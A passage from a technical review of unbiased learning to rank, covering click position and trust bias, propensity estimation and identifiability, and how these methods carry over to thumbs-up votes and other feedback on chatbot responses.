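where α_k = θ_k (e_k − f_k) and β_k = θ_k f_k. The term β_k is the chance that users click a result at rank k even if it is worthless, and α_k is how much that chance rises if the result is perfect. For simulations of a five-result list, Oosterhuis took values from a study of real clicks by Agarwal and colleagues. At rank 1, α was 0.35 and β was 0.65, so a worthless result would get a click 65% of the time. At rank 3, α was 0.55 and β was 0.15.

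With these values, two worthless results at ranks 1 and 3 have click rates of 0.65 and 0.15. To treat them equally, a developer would have to weight clicks at rank 3 about 4.3 times as heavily as clicks at rank 1. But two perfect results have click rates of 1 and 0.70, so clicks at rank 3 should count only 1.4 times as much. The right weight depends on the relevance, which the developer is trying to find out. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that, in general, no choice of weights can get even the order of results right unless e_k and f_k change by the same factor from one rank to another.

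Careless clicks are harmless if they are equally common at every rank. If e and f don't vary with k, dividing by θ_k gives (e − f)γ + f on average, which adds the same amount to every result and doesn't change their order. This is why Propensity SVM-Rank performed well even when simulated users clicked irrelevant results.

The solution is to subtract β_k before dividing:

average of (c − β_k)/α_k = (α_k γ + β_k − β_k)/α_k = γ

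Vardasbi and colleagues call this an affine correction, since an affine function multiplies a quantity by one number and adds another. Suppose two results, both with a relevance of 0.5, get 1,000 views each, the first at rank 1 and the second at rank 3. The first gets 825 clicks and the second 425. Subtracting the 650 and 150 clicks that worthless results would have received at those ranks leaves 175 and 275, and dividing these by 0.35 and 0.55 gives 500 for both.

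Unclicked results now count too. At rank 1, a click counts as (1 − 0.65)/0.35 = 1, while a view without a click counts as −0.65/0.35, or about −1.86. Skipping the top result is stronger evidence against its relevance than a click is for it when most people click that result out of habit.

In simulations on two search datasets, the affine correction produced better rankings than the weighting methods in every setting once there were more than a million clicks. Those methods included an earlier one that tried to correct trust bias through weights alone. When position bias was mild, the affine method came close to a ranker trained on the true relevances. When position bias was severe, it did no better than the other methods with few clicks, and sometimes slightly worse, but it was still improving at eight million clicks, the most tested. It worked well even when the researchers estimated α_k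 and β_k from the clicks themselves, although the estimates of α_k were often too low. The simulated clicks all came from the model that the correction assumes, so the results show what the method can do if users behave that way.

### Behavior that no such correction can undo

Oosterhuis (2022) proved in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* that, for nearly all published methods in the same family as the affine correction, no formula can handle every kind of click behavior. These methods replace each click or missing click with a number that depends on how the engine displayed the result, and then average the numbers. Such an average can recover relevance only if the chance of a click is an affine function of relevance. The α and β in that function may depend on the display but not on the result's relevance. If they depended on relevance, the developer would need to know the relevance in order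 to estimate it.

The cascade model meets this condition because a result's own relevance doesn't affect whether users reach it. The condition fails if users look at everything and then pick the best. In a standard model of such choices, the chance of choosing a result is its relevance divided by the total relevance of all results on the page. If the other results have a total relevance of 0.6, a result with relevance 0.2 is chosen 25% of the time, one with 0.4 is chosen 40% of the time, and one with 0.6 is chosen 50% of the time. Each step of 0.2 adds less than the one before because the result's own relevance is also part of the total, so no fixed α and β can describe this curve. With only two options, this choice model is the Bradley-Terry model that developers use for choices between chatbot responses, with relevance in place of e^r.

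The theory also treats a ranking's quality as the sum of separate contributions from its results, so ten copies of the same excellent page would get a perfect score even though searchers don't want duplicates.

Oosterhuis notes that even where the condition holds, estimates are rarely unbiased in practice. Real users seldom behave exactly as a model predicts, propensities are never perfectly accurate, and most researchers deliberately add bias by clipping their weights. Oosterhuis therefore suggests calling the field "debiased" rather than "unbiased" learning to rank.

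Fitting a model of user behavior directly to the data, as developers do with Bradley-Terry, can handle choices that break the affine rule. But a model can fit the clicks perfectly and still estimate the relevances incorrectly if other combinations of relevance and bias fit equally well.

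## How propensities are estimated, and when the data can reveal them

To use inverse propensity weighting, developers need to know how often users examine each rank. They can estimate this by moving results around and measuring how clicks change, or by fitting a model to existing clicks. Moving results gives more trustworthy estimates, but some users get a worse page.

Ranking answers by relevance requires only the ratios between the propensities at different ranks. Suppose a developer knows that users examine rank 3 a third as often as rank 1, but not that the true propensities are 0.3 and 0.9. If the developer sets them to 1/3 and 1, weighting leaves A's click rate at 0.36 and raises B's from 0.18 to 0.54. Both results are nine-tenths of the true relevance, so B still ranks above A.

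### Shuffling and swapping results

The simplest experiment shows a small share of users their results in random order. Every rank then gets the same mix of good and bad results, so any difference in clicks must come from examination:

θ_k / θ_1 = click rate at rank k ÷ click rate at rank 1

Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, prove that this works under the position-based model. They also explain that companies dislike it because shuffling puts irrelevant results at the top and the company has to repeat the experiment whenever users' behavior changes. Shuffling may also change the attention it is supposed to measure. The Cornell students looked further down the page when their results were in reverse order, and people reading a shuffled page may do the same.

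Joachims and colleagues disturbed users less by swapping the top result with one from a lower rank. In the earlier example, users click A at a rate of 0.36 at rank 1 and 0.12 when it moves to rank 3. A's relevance is the same in both places, so it cancels:

(θ_1 × γ_A) / (θ_3 × γ_A) = 0.36 / 0.12 = 3

The developer learns that users examine rank 1 three times as often as rank 3 without learning how relevant A is. A single page rarely gets enough clicks to measure this ratio, so developers pool many searches and randomly choose whether to swap the two results in each one. The results that stay at the top then have the same average relevance as those that move down, even if no search repeats.

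Moving the best result to tenth place annoys users. An experiment can instead swap only neighbouring results and multiply the estimated propensity ratios, so that θ_3/θ_1 = (θ_2/θ_1) × (θ_3/θ_2). This worsens the ranking less, but an error in one ratio carries over to every rank below it.

Swaps give misleading ratios when examination depends on more than rank. Suppose users follow the cascade model, with A first, C second and B third, and relevances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. In this order, 30% of users reach rank 3. Swapping A and B puts a more relevant result on top, so only (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 20% of users reach A at rank 3. The experiment would give a ratio of 0.2 instead of 0.3. Under trust bias, a worthless result loses a larger share of its clicks than a perfect one when moved down the page, so the ratio between two ranks depends on the result's relevance.

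### Harvesting swaps from past rankers

A company that has used several rankers has often made these swaps already. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018) call using such data "intervention harvesting" in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*. Suppose a company randomly assigns searches to two rankers, one of which puts A first and the other third. If the first ranker handles 9,000 searches for this query and the second 1,000, A gets 3,240 clicks at rank 1 and 120 at rank 3. Dividing clicks by searches gives 0.36 and 0.12, the same as in the swap experiment.

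To combine many pages, a developer selects results that one ranker puts at rank k and another at rank j. If n_k is the number of searches that went to rankers placing a given result at rank k, then

θ_k / θ_j = (sum of 1/n_k over clicks at rank k) ÷ (sum of 1/n_j over clicks at rank j)

Each search needs to occur only once, because the developer can work out where the other ranker would have put the result.

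Agarwal and colleagues compared three ways of using these ratios. PivotOne uses only results that moved between rank 1 and the rank in question. AdjacentChain multiplies the ratios for neighbouring ranks. AllPairs uses every pair of ranks. It estimates an examination probability for each rank and an average relevance for each pair of ranks by finding the values that best fit the clicks, then discards the relevances. In simulations, AdjacentChain needed at least ten times as much data as AllPairs to reach the same accuracy, and PivotOne usually did worse than AdjacentChain.

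The researchers then tried AllPairs on a search engine for scientific papers, using half of about 53,000 searches for harvesting and half for a swap experiment. The two sets of estimates mostly agreed, and the harvested ones were more precise. The three rankers in this test ordered papers very differently, with only about 7% of papers holding the same rank in all three. In a test on Google Drive's search, two rankers gave the same top five for three-quarters of searches, but AllPairs came close to the results of an earlier swap experiment.

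Harvesting fails if the rankers are identical, and it can give misleading estimates if they handled different kinds of searches. A shop that replaced its ranker in December would compare Christmas shoppers with November shoppers, whose interest in the same product may differ. Random assignment avoids this problem. Because harvesting needs no new experiment, developers can also estimate separate ratios for different situations, such as searches for a particular site and searches for information. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends the method to examination that varies with context.

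### Fitting examination and relevance together

A company with only one ranker and no wish to experiment can try to estimate examination and relevance from the same clicks. The usual method is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the missing information and refitting the model to those guesses. A click shows that the user examined the result and found it relevant. When there is no click, the current estimates give

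P(examined | no click) = θ_k (1 − γ) / (1 − θ_k γ)

P(relevant | no click) = γ (1 − θ_k) / (1 − θ_k γ)

The new θ_k is the average chance of examination over everything shown at rank k, counting each click as 1. The method updates relevance in the same way.

B has 1,000 views at rank 3, of which 180 led to clicks. If the current estimates are already correct, at 0.3 for examination and 0.6 for relevance, the formulas imply that 120 of the 820 users who didn't click examined B and 420 would have found it relevant. Adding the 180 who clicked to each group gives 300 and 600 out of 1,000, so the estimates don't change and the procedure stops.

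*Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search* (Wang, Golbandi and colleagues, 2018) uses a version that predicts relevance from features instead of estimating it page by page, because people rarely repeat searches of their own email. Accurate propensities then depend on a good relevance model. If top results are better in some way that the features don't capture, the method will attribute their extra clicks to rank. Agarwal and colleagues point out that building an accurate relevance model is as hard as the ranking problem itself.

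On Google Drive, their expectation-maximisation estimates were far from those of the swap experiment, though closer than raw click rates were. Rough estimates can still help. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018), a study at eBay, found that rankers trained with expectation-maximisation weights did better on past data than an uncorrected ranker. Weights from a method that doesn't model relevance did better still.

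The dual learning algorithm of Ai and colleagues trains the ranker and the propensity model at the same time. A click requires both examination and relevance, so dividing clicks by relevance reveals examination, just as dividing by examination reveals relevance. For each batch of searches, the algorithm weights the clicks twice:

weight when training the ranker = θ_1 / θ_k

weight when training the propensity model = γ_top / γ_d

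Here γ_top is the estimated relevance of the first result on the page, and γ_d is that of the clicked result. Each model's latest estimates supply the weights for the other. An error in one model can therefore pass to the other. When the propensity model settles,

estimated θ_1/θ_k = true θ_1/θ_k × (true relevance ratio ÷ estimated relevance ratio)

where the relevance ratios compare results at rank 1 with results at rank k. Suppose A always appears first and B third, and the ranker wrongly treats them as equally relevant. The true ratio of their relevances is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so the estimated ratio of examination is 3 × 0.67 = 2. Doubling B's click rate of 0.18 gives 0.36, the same as A's, which seems to confirm that the two are equally relevant. The two errors support each other, and the clicks don't contradict them.

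Ai and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the best ranker and propensities if each loss has a simple enough shape that training can't get stuck in a false minimum. The proof doesn't cover the deep neural network they used as a ranker. In simulations, that network still beat rankers trained with propensities estimated from shuffled results, and on 3.3 million sessions from a commercial search engine it beat rankers trained on the output of two click models.

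### When the clicks can't settle the question

The error in the last example comes from the data. If A appears only at rank 1 and B only at rank 3, many combinations of examination and relevance predict the same clicks:

| θ_1 | A's relevance | θ_3 | B's relevance | Predicted click rates for A and B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.36 and 0.18 | B |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.36 and 0.18 | equal |
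| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.36 and 0.18 | A |

More clicks would only make the estimates of the click rates, 0.36 and 0.18, more precise. Expectation-maximisation would stay at any of these rows if it started there. But if A also appears at rank 3, the three rows predict click rates of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.36 there, and only the first matches the observed rate of 0.12.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Identifiability Matters* that relevance is identifiable, apart from a common scale, exactly when results have moved between ranks enough to link every rank to every other. Two ranks are linked directly if some result has appeared at both, and indirectly if a chain of direct links joins them.

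To see why, suppose another solution doubles θ_1. It must halve A's relevance to keep A's click rate at rank 1 the same. If A has also appeared at rank 3, the solution must then double θ_3 as well. Repeating this along every line doubles the propensity at every rank, which doesn't affect the order of results. If results move among ranks 1 to 5 and among ranks 6 to 10 but never between the two groups, each group can have its own multiplier. Then we can't tell from the clicks whether the lower group gets fewer clicks because its results are worse or because fewer people look at them.

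The condition also applies outside ranking. With chatbot votes, each dot would be a circumstance that affects whether people vote, and the same response, or a very similar one, would have to appear in more than one circumstance.

Joining K separate groups takes only K − 1 swaps, far fewer than random swapping across all searches. Chen and colleagues choose swaps that give precise answers with the fewest views, using a cost of

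1/(click rate at one rank) + 1/(click rate at the other) − 2

The number of views needed when A is moved between ranks 1 and 3 is proportional to 1/0.36 + 1/0.12 − 2, or about 9.1. B's click rates at those ranks are 0.54 and 0.18, which gives about 5.4, so the developer would need about 40% fewer views by moving B instead. When swaps aren't possible, a developer can assume that two similar ranks, such as 3 and 4, get equal attention. This joins the groups but adds an error that grows with the true difference between the ranks.

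Chen and colleagues simulated clicks on ranks that formed two separate groups. The dual learning algorithm, regression-based expectation-maximisation and the two-tower model all predicted clicks almost perfectly, but the correlations between their relevance estimates and true relevance were only 0.71, 0.58 and 0.83, respectively. With one added swap, the correlations rose to 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00. Assuming equal attention at two neighbouring ranks gave correlations of about 0.98 for all three.

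Real logs can also fail to meet the condition. In TianGong-ST, a large public search log, the researchers treated each combination of rank and result type as a separate circumstance, and the log split into 2,900 unconnected groups. In two other datasets, ranks alone formed a connected graph, but adding 20 randomly assigned types of context disconnected the graph in one, and adding 200 disconnected it in the other. Including more of the factors that affect attention may make a model more realistic, but it requires more varied data.

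### When similar pages can replace swaps

Chen and colleagues' condition requires the same features to appear at different ranks. Hager and colleagues proved that, for two-tower models, similar features can be enough. In their theorem, two ranks are connected if the ranges of features seen at them overlap. If these overlaps connect all the ranks and the relevance tower is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in features can't make its score jump, the model is approximately identifiable up to an added constant.

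Two-tower models add scores, so an alternative solution can raise the score for rank k by Δ_k and lower the relevance scores there by the same amount. Suppose page x_1 appears at rank k and a similar page x_2 at rank j. Then

|Δ_k − Δ_j| ≤ 2L × (distance between x_1 and x_2)

where L is the most that the relevance score can change per unit of distance between features. If L is 1 and the pages are 0.05 apart, the two shifts can differ by at most 0.1. The closer the pages, the less room there is to trade relevance against position.

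In simulations with a million search sessions, models that used features recovered the position bias even when no page ever changed rank. A model with a separate relevance score for every page failed until the researchers swapped pages between ranks. The simulated users behaved as the models assumed, so the models may do worse on real data. Overlap becomes rarer as a developer adds features, because two pages are less likely to match on all of them. A deep network's scores can also differ sharply between similar pages, which makes L large and the guarantee weak.

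### How the ranker that collected the data affects training

Several researchers had found that two-tower models got worse when a better ranker had collected their training data. This is worrying for companies, which are always trying to improve their rankers. Hager and colleagues explain it with a condition that the trained model must satisfy:

sum of π(d, k | q) × (actual click rate − predicted click rate) = 0

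The term π(d, k | q) is how often the logging policy puts page d at rank k for query q. The sum must be zero for each page across the ranks it has held, and for each rank across the pages shown there. If the model is identifiable and can match every click rate, all the errors are zero and π makes no difference, so a logging policy that puts the best pages on top adds no bias.

If the model can't match the click rates, fitting it means trading some errors against others, and π determines how much each error counts. Suppose users like pages from a well-known publisher and the ranker puts them first, but the new model's inputs don't include the publisher. The model will then attribute the extra clicks at rank 1 to position. If those pages had appeared equally often at every rank, the missing input would have distorted the comparison between ranks much less.

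The researchers simulated this kind of missing information by hiding 36 of the 136 features the ranker used. They also trained a linear model on relevance that wasn't linear. In both cases, the estimates of position bias got worse as the ranker's placement became less random. The same happened when the ranker put the worst pages first, so the problem is consistent placement rather than good ranking itself. Some of the earlier evidence came from simulations that sorted pages by experts' labels, which gave the ranker information the model never had. Replacing the labels with a trained ranker greatly reduced the effect.

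One remedy is to weight every view by 1/π, whether or not the user clicked, so that the data count as if every page had appeared equally often at every rank. In the simulations, this removed the bias that the ranker had added, but not the bias from the model's own errors. The weighting couldn't help when each page had appeared at only one rank.

### The test on Baidu's search logs

Most evidence for these corrections comes from simulated clicks. In 2022, researchers released a log of 1.2 billion search sessions from Baidu, with expert relevance labels for about 7,000 queries. They tested four correction methods and found none significantly better overall than training on raw clicks.

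*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) found that the original test took its propensities from a software library, not from Baidu's own clicks, and that all its rankers did worse than putting the results in random order. In a 2023 contest, Chen, Li and colleagues had trained a model on clicks that stopped improving at a low score, and they suspected a bug in the official code (*THUIR at WSDM Cup 2023 Task 1*, 2023).

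Hager and colleagues removed placeholder results, which made up more than a fifth of the data, and repeated the comparison with 1.8 million sessions for training. They found a strong position bias with three versions of intervention harvesting and with regression-based expectation-maximisation. They then trained rankers with and without corrections and scored them against the expert labels.

One of the methods was pairwise debiasing, from *Unbiased LambdaMART* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2019). It compares clicked with unclicked results and estimates a bias for each. It assumes that the ratio between the chance of no click and the chance of irrelevance is the same for every result at a given rank. Under the position-based model, the ratio differs between results. At rank 3 it is 0.88/0.6, or about 1.5, for A and 0.82/0.4, or about 2.1, for B. Oosterhuis has also questioned the method's theoretical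 basis.

The rankers in the table used the output of a language model the researchers had trained on Baidu's data. The ranking score adds up the experts' grades for the top ten results, giving more weight to higher ranks. Click error measures how badly a model predicts clicks, and applies only to models that score each result separately.

| How the ranker learns | Correction | Ranking score (higher is better) | Click error (lower is better) |
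|---|---|---|---|
| One result at a time | None | 7.55 | 0.221 |
| One result at a time | Two-tower | 7.64 | 0.213 |
| One result at a time | Expectation-maximisation | 7.66 | 0.215 |
| One result at a time | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.44 | 0.214 |
| Whole list | None | 7.84 | – |
| Whole list | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.89 | – |
| Whole list | Dual learning algorithm | 7.89 | – |
| Pairs, weighted by effect on the ranking | None | 8.23 | – |
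| Pairs, weighted by effect on the ranking | Pairwise debiasing | 8.22 | – |

Every correction improved click prediction, but the gains in ranking were small or absent, and inverse propensity weighting made the one-at-a-time ranker worse. Changing how the ranker learned mattered much more than correcting for position. BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s that uses no clicks, scored 9.54. The contest team had also found it hard to beat. Even with BM25 added to their inputs, the rankers trained on clicks produced worse rankings than BM25 alone.

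Corrections had larger effects when the researchers applied them while training the language model itself, but they could raise or lower the score. The two-tower method raised the score of a model that judged results one at a time from 7.25 to 7.46, while inverse propensity weighting lowered it to 6.30. Among models trained on whole lists, the uncorrected version scored highest, at 8.48, compared with 7.80 for the dual learning algorithm and 7.45 for inverse propensity weighting.

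Hager and colleagues doubt that identifiability was the problem, because four ways of estimating position bias gave similar answers. That agreement is only partly reassuring, since all four used the same log. Baidu probably changed the pages' ranks in response to information about the search that the log leaves out, rather than at random. If so, the same page may have been more relevant to the people who saw it near the top.

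Users may also behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows. More elaborate click models succeeded in the later CLAX experiments, which gives this explanation some support. The expert labels were also a difficult test, because only 13% of the labelled queries appeared in the training data, and the experts judged pages from the top thousand candidates, while the rankers had trained only on the top ten.

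Finally, users and experts may want different things, as in Chapelle and Zhang's comparison with editors. A user partway through a series of searches may click a page that an expert, who sees only the query, would grade low.

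## What happens between reading a chatbot response and voting on it

People click a search result to open the page they want. Chatbot users already have their answer before they can vote, so voting gives them no immediate benefit, and it takes a moment. Many people who like a response never vote, and a model of votes has to account for this.

### The steps of a vote

A thumbs-up enters the log only after five things have happened. The chatbot displays a response, the user reads at least some of it, likes it, decides to vote and presses the right button. The log contains only responses that the chatbot displayed, so the first step has a probability of 1. The others multiply, each depending on the steps before it:

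P(thumbs-up) = P(reads) × P(likes | reads) × P(decides to vote | reads and likes) × P(presses thumbs-up | reads, likes and decides to vote)

The position-based model of clicks multiplies only two factors, θ_k and γ_d. The table compares the two models, using invented probabilities for one response.

| Step | Probability | Counterpart for clicks |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot displays the response | 1 | The engine displays the result |
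| The user reads enough to judge it | 0.8 | Examination, θ_k |
| The user likes it | 0.75 | Relevance, γ_d |
| The user decides to vote | 0.02 | None |
| The user presses the right button | 1 | None |

The click model has no counterpart to the decision to vote because it assumes that everyone who examines a result and finds it relevant will click it. Of 1,000 users who receive this response, 800 read it, 600 like it and 12 give it a thumbs-up. A developer who copied the search correction would divide 0.012, the share of users who gave a thumbs-up, by 0.8, the chance of reading, and estimate that 1.5% of readers like the response, when 75% do.

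To get 0.75, the developer must also divide by 0.02. Suppose the 200 readers who disliked the response vote at the same rate as those who liked it. They add 4 thumbs-down, so the log contains 16 votes per 1,000 responses. The voting propensity is therefore 0.016, and 0.012/0.016 = 0.75. The developer can calculate this propensity from the log without separately measuring how often people read responses and how often readers vote. For a single response, the calculation gives the same answer as the share of votes that are positive, 12 out of 16. The calculation fails if readers who like a response vote at a different rate from those who dislike it (verdict-dependent voting).

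Users may also give a thumbs-up to a response they dislike, by accident or as a joke. These votes resemble the clicks that irrelevant results get through trust bias, and dividing by a propensity doesn't remove them.

### How often users react

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google programmers who used the company's internal coding chatbot. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from February to August 2025 for Asta, a research assistant that finds scientific papers and writes reports with citations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) studied BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022. Voting was optional in all three. *Advancing Clinical Genomic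 Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) instead asked participants to submit feedback on each analysis they completed with an AI system.

| Product | Signal | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Heart | About 0.1% of messages | Han and colleagues |
| Google's coding chatbot | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations | Nam and colleagues |
| Asta | Thumbs up or down | Under 2% of reports | Haddad and colleagues |
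| BlenderBot 3 | Thumbs up or down | 4% to 5% of the bot's messages, 19% of conversations, 31% of users | Xu and colleagues |
| Genomics assistant | Feedback on request | 96 submissions for 111 conversations | *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* |

The BlenderBot figures depend heavily on what the researchers count. Conversations averaged 23 messages, about half of them from the bot, so a user could skip nearly every vote and still count as someone who gave feedback.

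Some papers confuse the share of users who give feedback with the share of messages or conversations that receive it. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) write in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that only 1% to 3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up. They cite *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which cites a May 2024 blog post from the software vendor Nebuly. The range is plausible for messages or conversations, but as a share of users it is far below BlenderBot's 31%.

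The genomics researchers got about 0.86 submissions per conversation, roughly forty times the rate at which conversations with Google's chatbot received a vote. This figure isn't an exact response rate, because one analysis could take several conversations, and study participants are more cooperative than the general public. Still, it suggests that ordinary users have opinions about the responses but rarely bother to vote. Nam and colleagues likewise attribute the low rate at Google to programmers' reluctance to interrupt their work.

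Users also react to a response in their next message. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the mood of each follow-up message, and found it negative in about 7% of turns and positive in about 1%. The model's labels matched human judgement 75% of the time. Wang and colleagues used a set of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations, of which GPT-4 had labelled 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. Dissatisfied users have more reason to write, because a complaint can get them a better answer while praise gets them nothing, so the imbalance doesn't mean that most users were unhappy.

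Users copy a response or click a link in it for their own benefit, which makes these actions more like clicking a search result. Haddad and colleagues found that clicks on links to papers were better than thumbs at predicting whether people would return to Asta. But users copy only text they need somewhere else. Regenerating a response usually suggests that the first one fell short, though some users may just be curious what else the chatbot would write. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, ChatGPT's interface in May 2023 followed a regeneration with a question about whether the new response was better, worse or the same. The question turns an ambiguous action into a comparison, but only when users answer it. Published rates for copies, regenerations and side-by-side choices are harder to find than rates for thumbs.

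Leaving is even harder to interpret. In the cascade model of search, people leave because they have found what they wanted. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, made the opposite assumption for BlenderBot, a social chatbot, treating a reply as a sign that the previous message was good. They trained a model to predict replies and used it to pick the best of 20 candidate messages. Crowdworkers liked the chosen messages no better than the original chatbot's. The share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, possibly because provocative messages get more replies. When the researchers instead chose messages likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words, crowdworkers preferred the results, and only 8.5% were controversial.

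Whether users come back is a similarly rough measure. At Google, a programmer's average mood in one four-week period correlated at only 0.15 with whether they used the chatbot in the next.

### What the buttons ask of users

The design of the buttons affects both who votes and what a vote means. In 2023, ChatGPT showed a text box after a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and BlenderBot asked users who pressed thumbs-down to choose a reason. Developers learn more about each vote from these follow-ups, but a user who expects them may not bother to vote. OpenAI puts a thumbs-down button on responses in its Playground, a site where developers try out its models. If an interface has only that button, developers can't use the votes to distinguish a satisfied user from one who never votes.

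Developers also choose whether users rate single outputs or whole conversations. Microsoft's design guidance recommends letting people rate each output separately. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser add-on that lets people do this on one chat interface and also rate the whole conversation afterwards. A rating of the whole conversation would give some credit to a useful clarifying question, even if nobody would have voted for it on its own, but it would give the same credit to every other message, including the bad ones.

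Voting can also reduce users' privacy. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who have opted out of training can still vote, but the company may then train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers its business products, says the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a vote and may use the feedback to train models. Both policies were in force in August 2026. Someone who has just discussed a medical problem or a client's contract therefore has a reason not to vote that is unrelated to the response's quality.

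These policies allow the companies to train on votes but don't specify how much they do so. OpenAI and Meta have provided more direct evidence. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had used thumbs data in a reward signal for ChatGPT, and Meta researchers described training on heart reactions in 2025 and on thumbs-up votes in 2026.

The policies also affect whether a developer can correct for bias in the votes. To estimate a voting propensity, the developer needs data on responses that got no vote. If users have opted out, the training data may include the conversations they voted on but none of the others. Anthropic also removes user and customer IDs from feedback before using it, and doesn't combine it with the person's other conversations. This protects users, but it makes it hard to tell a habitual voter from a first-time voter and weight their votes differently.

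Some users may doubt that feedback achieves anything. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of what stops people from giving chatbots good feedback, found that users have trouble checking whether a chatbot has incorporated their corrections. The effect of a thumbs-up is even harder to see, since any change comes months later in a new model.

### Three kinds of position in a chat

Position means rank in search, but in a chat it can mean a response's place on the screen, a passage's place within a long response or a turn in the conversation.

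When a chatbot shows two responses side by side, a response's position on the screen is the closest equivalent to rank in a list of results. The company can randomly choose which response goes on the left without changing the text of either. Position may still affect how users judge a response, as well as how much attention they give it.

People may stop reading a response before the end, so the last paragraph of a long answer may go unread, like the eighth search result. But users normally cast one vote for the whole response, so there are no separate votes on paragraphs to weight. Developers also can't shuffle the paragraphs, because later ones usually depend on earlier ones.

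Stopping early can also change how a user votes. Suppose a chatbot plans a five-day trip and sends the traveller to a closed museum on the last day. A user who reads only the first two days may give the plan a thumbs-up, while one who reads to the end may not. In the position-based model, examination affects only whether a user judges a result, but how much of a long response a user reads also affects what they think of it.

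Asta is unusual in recording some of this reading. Each section of its reports stays folded until the user opens it, and each has its own feedback buttons. A user who never opened a section saw at most its title and a one-sentence summary. A developer could estimate how often people open the third section and weight the votes on it accordingly. But people open the sections that interest them, so those who read the third section may like it more than other users would have. Haddad and colleagues found that users jumped back and forth between reports and the evidence behind them, so a click model that assumes people read from top to bottom would fit poorly.

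A response's turn in the conversation also affects votes, but a developer can't move the response to another turn without changing its value to the reader.

### Measuring reading with a webcam

Chang and colleagues tried to use ordinary webcams to measure how much of a response each user read, which developers otherwise have to infer from votes. Their dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 questions from 59 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who asked chatbots about topics they had chosen from a list. The workers compared two responses side by side for 695 of the questions and rated a single response for the rest. Ten times a second, the website recorded the position of the mouse and an estimate of where the worker was looking.

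On average, workers paid most attention to the early part of a response. They soon reached the end of short responses and went back over them, but spent more of their time near the beginning of longer ones. They concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand response. On the left, where they read faster, their attention centered around the end of the first line and the start of the next few. Individual workers differed widely from these averages, as some read steadily to the end and others barely read at all.

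Mouse position was a good indicator of where workers were reading only when a response was long enough to need scrolling. With short responses, they could leave the mouse anywhere, and its position had little to do with where they were looking.

Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which of two responses a worker preferred. Reward models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 64% using the mouse and gaze records and the lengths of the question and responses. Its accuracy was 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data.

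Some of the nine-point gain probably has other causes. The researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements by looking at all the data, including the pairs they later used for testing, which tends to inflate results. With all the measurements, the random forest scored 61%. They also changed the type of model. When they gave the mouse and gaze measurements to one of the text-based models, its accuracy rose only from 55% to 59%.

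Better predictions didn't always produce better chatbots. The researchers trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences and had GPT-4.1 mini score the responses from 1 to 10. Preferences predicted from text alone raised the average score by 0.12. Using the mouse data raised it by 0.35, but adding the gaze data cut the gain to 0.19. The researchers suspect the random forest had fitted noise in the webcam data.

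These records predict preferences because people spend longer on a response they like and are more likely to finish it, but this is also the main difficulty for inverse propensity weighting. A searcher has to look at a result before judging it, whereas a chatbot user judges a response while reading and may stop because it is bad. Reading time therefore reflects how much the user likes the response as well as how much attention they gave it, so dividing by it can remove part of the preference the developer wants to learn.

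For example, suppose 80% of users like response A and 40% like response B. Of the users who like a response, 80% finish it, compared with 40% of those who don't. Then 72% of users finish A and 56% finish B. If 2% of satisfied users vote, whether or not they finish, A gets 16 thumbs-up per 1,000 users and B gets 8, which is the correct two-to-one ratio. A developer who treated finishing as examination would divide these counts by 0.72 and 0.56, getting about 22 and 14. This would reduce the ratio to about 1.6 to one, even though the raw votes were unbiased.

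A developer could avoid this by measuring something that happens before the user judges the response, such as whether it appeared on the screen. This measurement would reveal less about how much the user read, but the quality of the response could not have influenced it.

IFLLM also can't show how people decide to vote, because the workers had to rate every response before asking the next question. They were paid, had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and knew a camera was following their eyes, so they probably read more carefully than people at home. Just 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks. The website used large text to help the eye-tracking software, which needed only 70% accuracy in a calibration test. Mouse movements are easier to collect from ordinary users, but Chang and colleagues warn that companies might track them without consent.

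### Who voted on BlenderBot 3

BlenderBot 3 is old and weak by today's standards, but Meta released its conversations and votes. Xu and colleagues checked the votes against other people's opinions. Their analysis covers about 228,000 conversations with adults in the United States between August and November 2022. Likes and dislikes were about equally common.

The researchers classed about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial because a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Many of the users in these conversations were testing the bot or being abusive. Users liked 1.5% of the bot's messages in adversarial conversations, compared with 2.6% in the others. A chatbot's approval rate could therefore fall because it attracted more such users, even if the chatbot itself hadn't changed.

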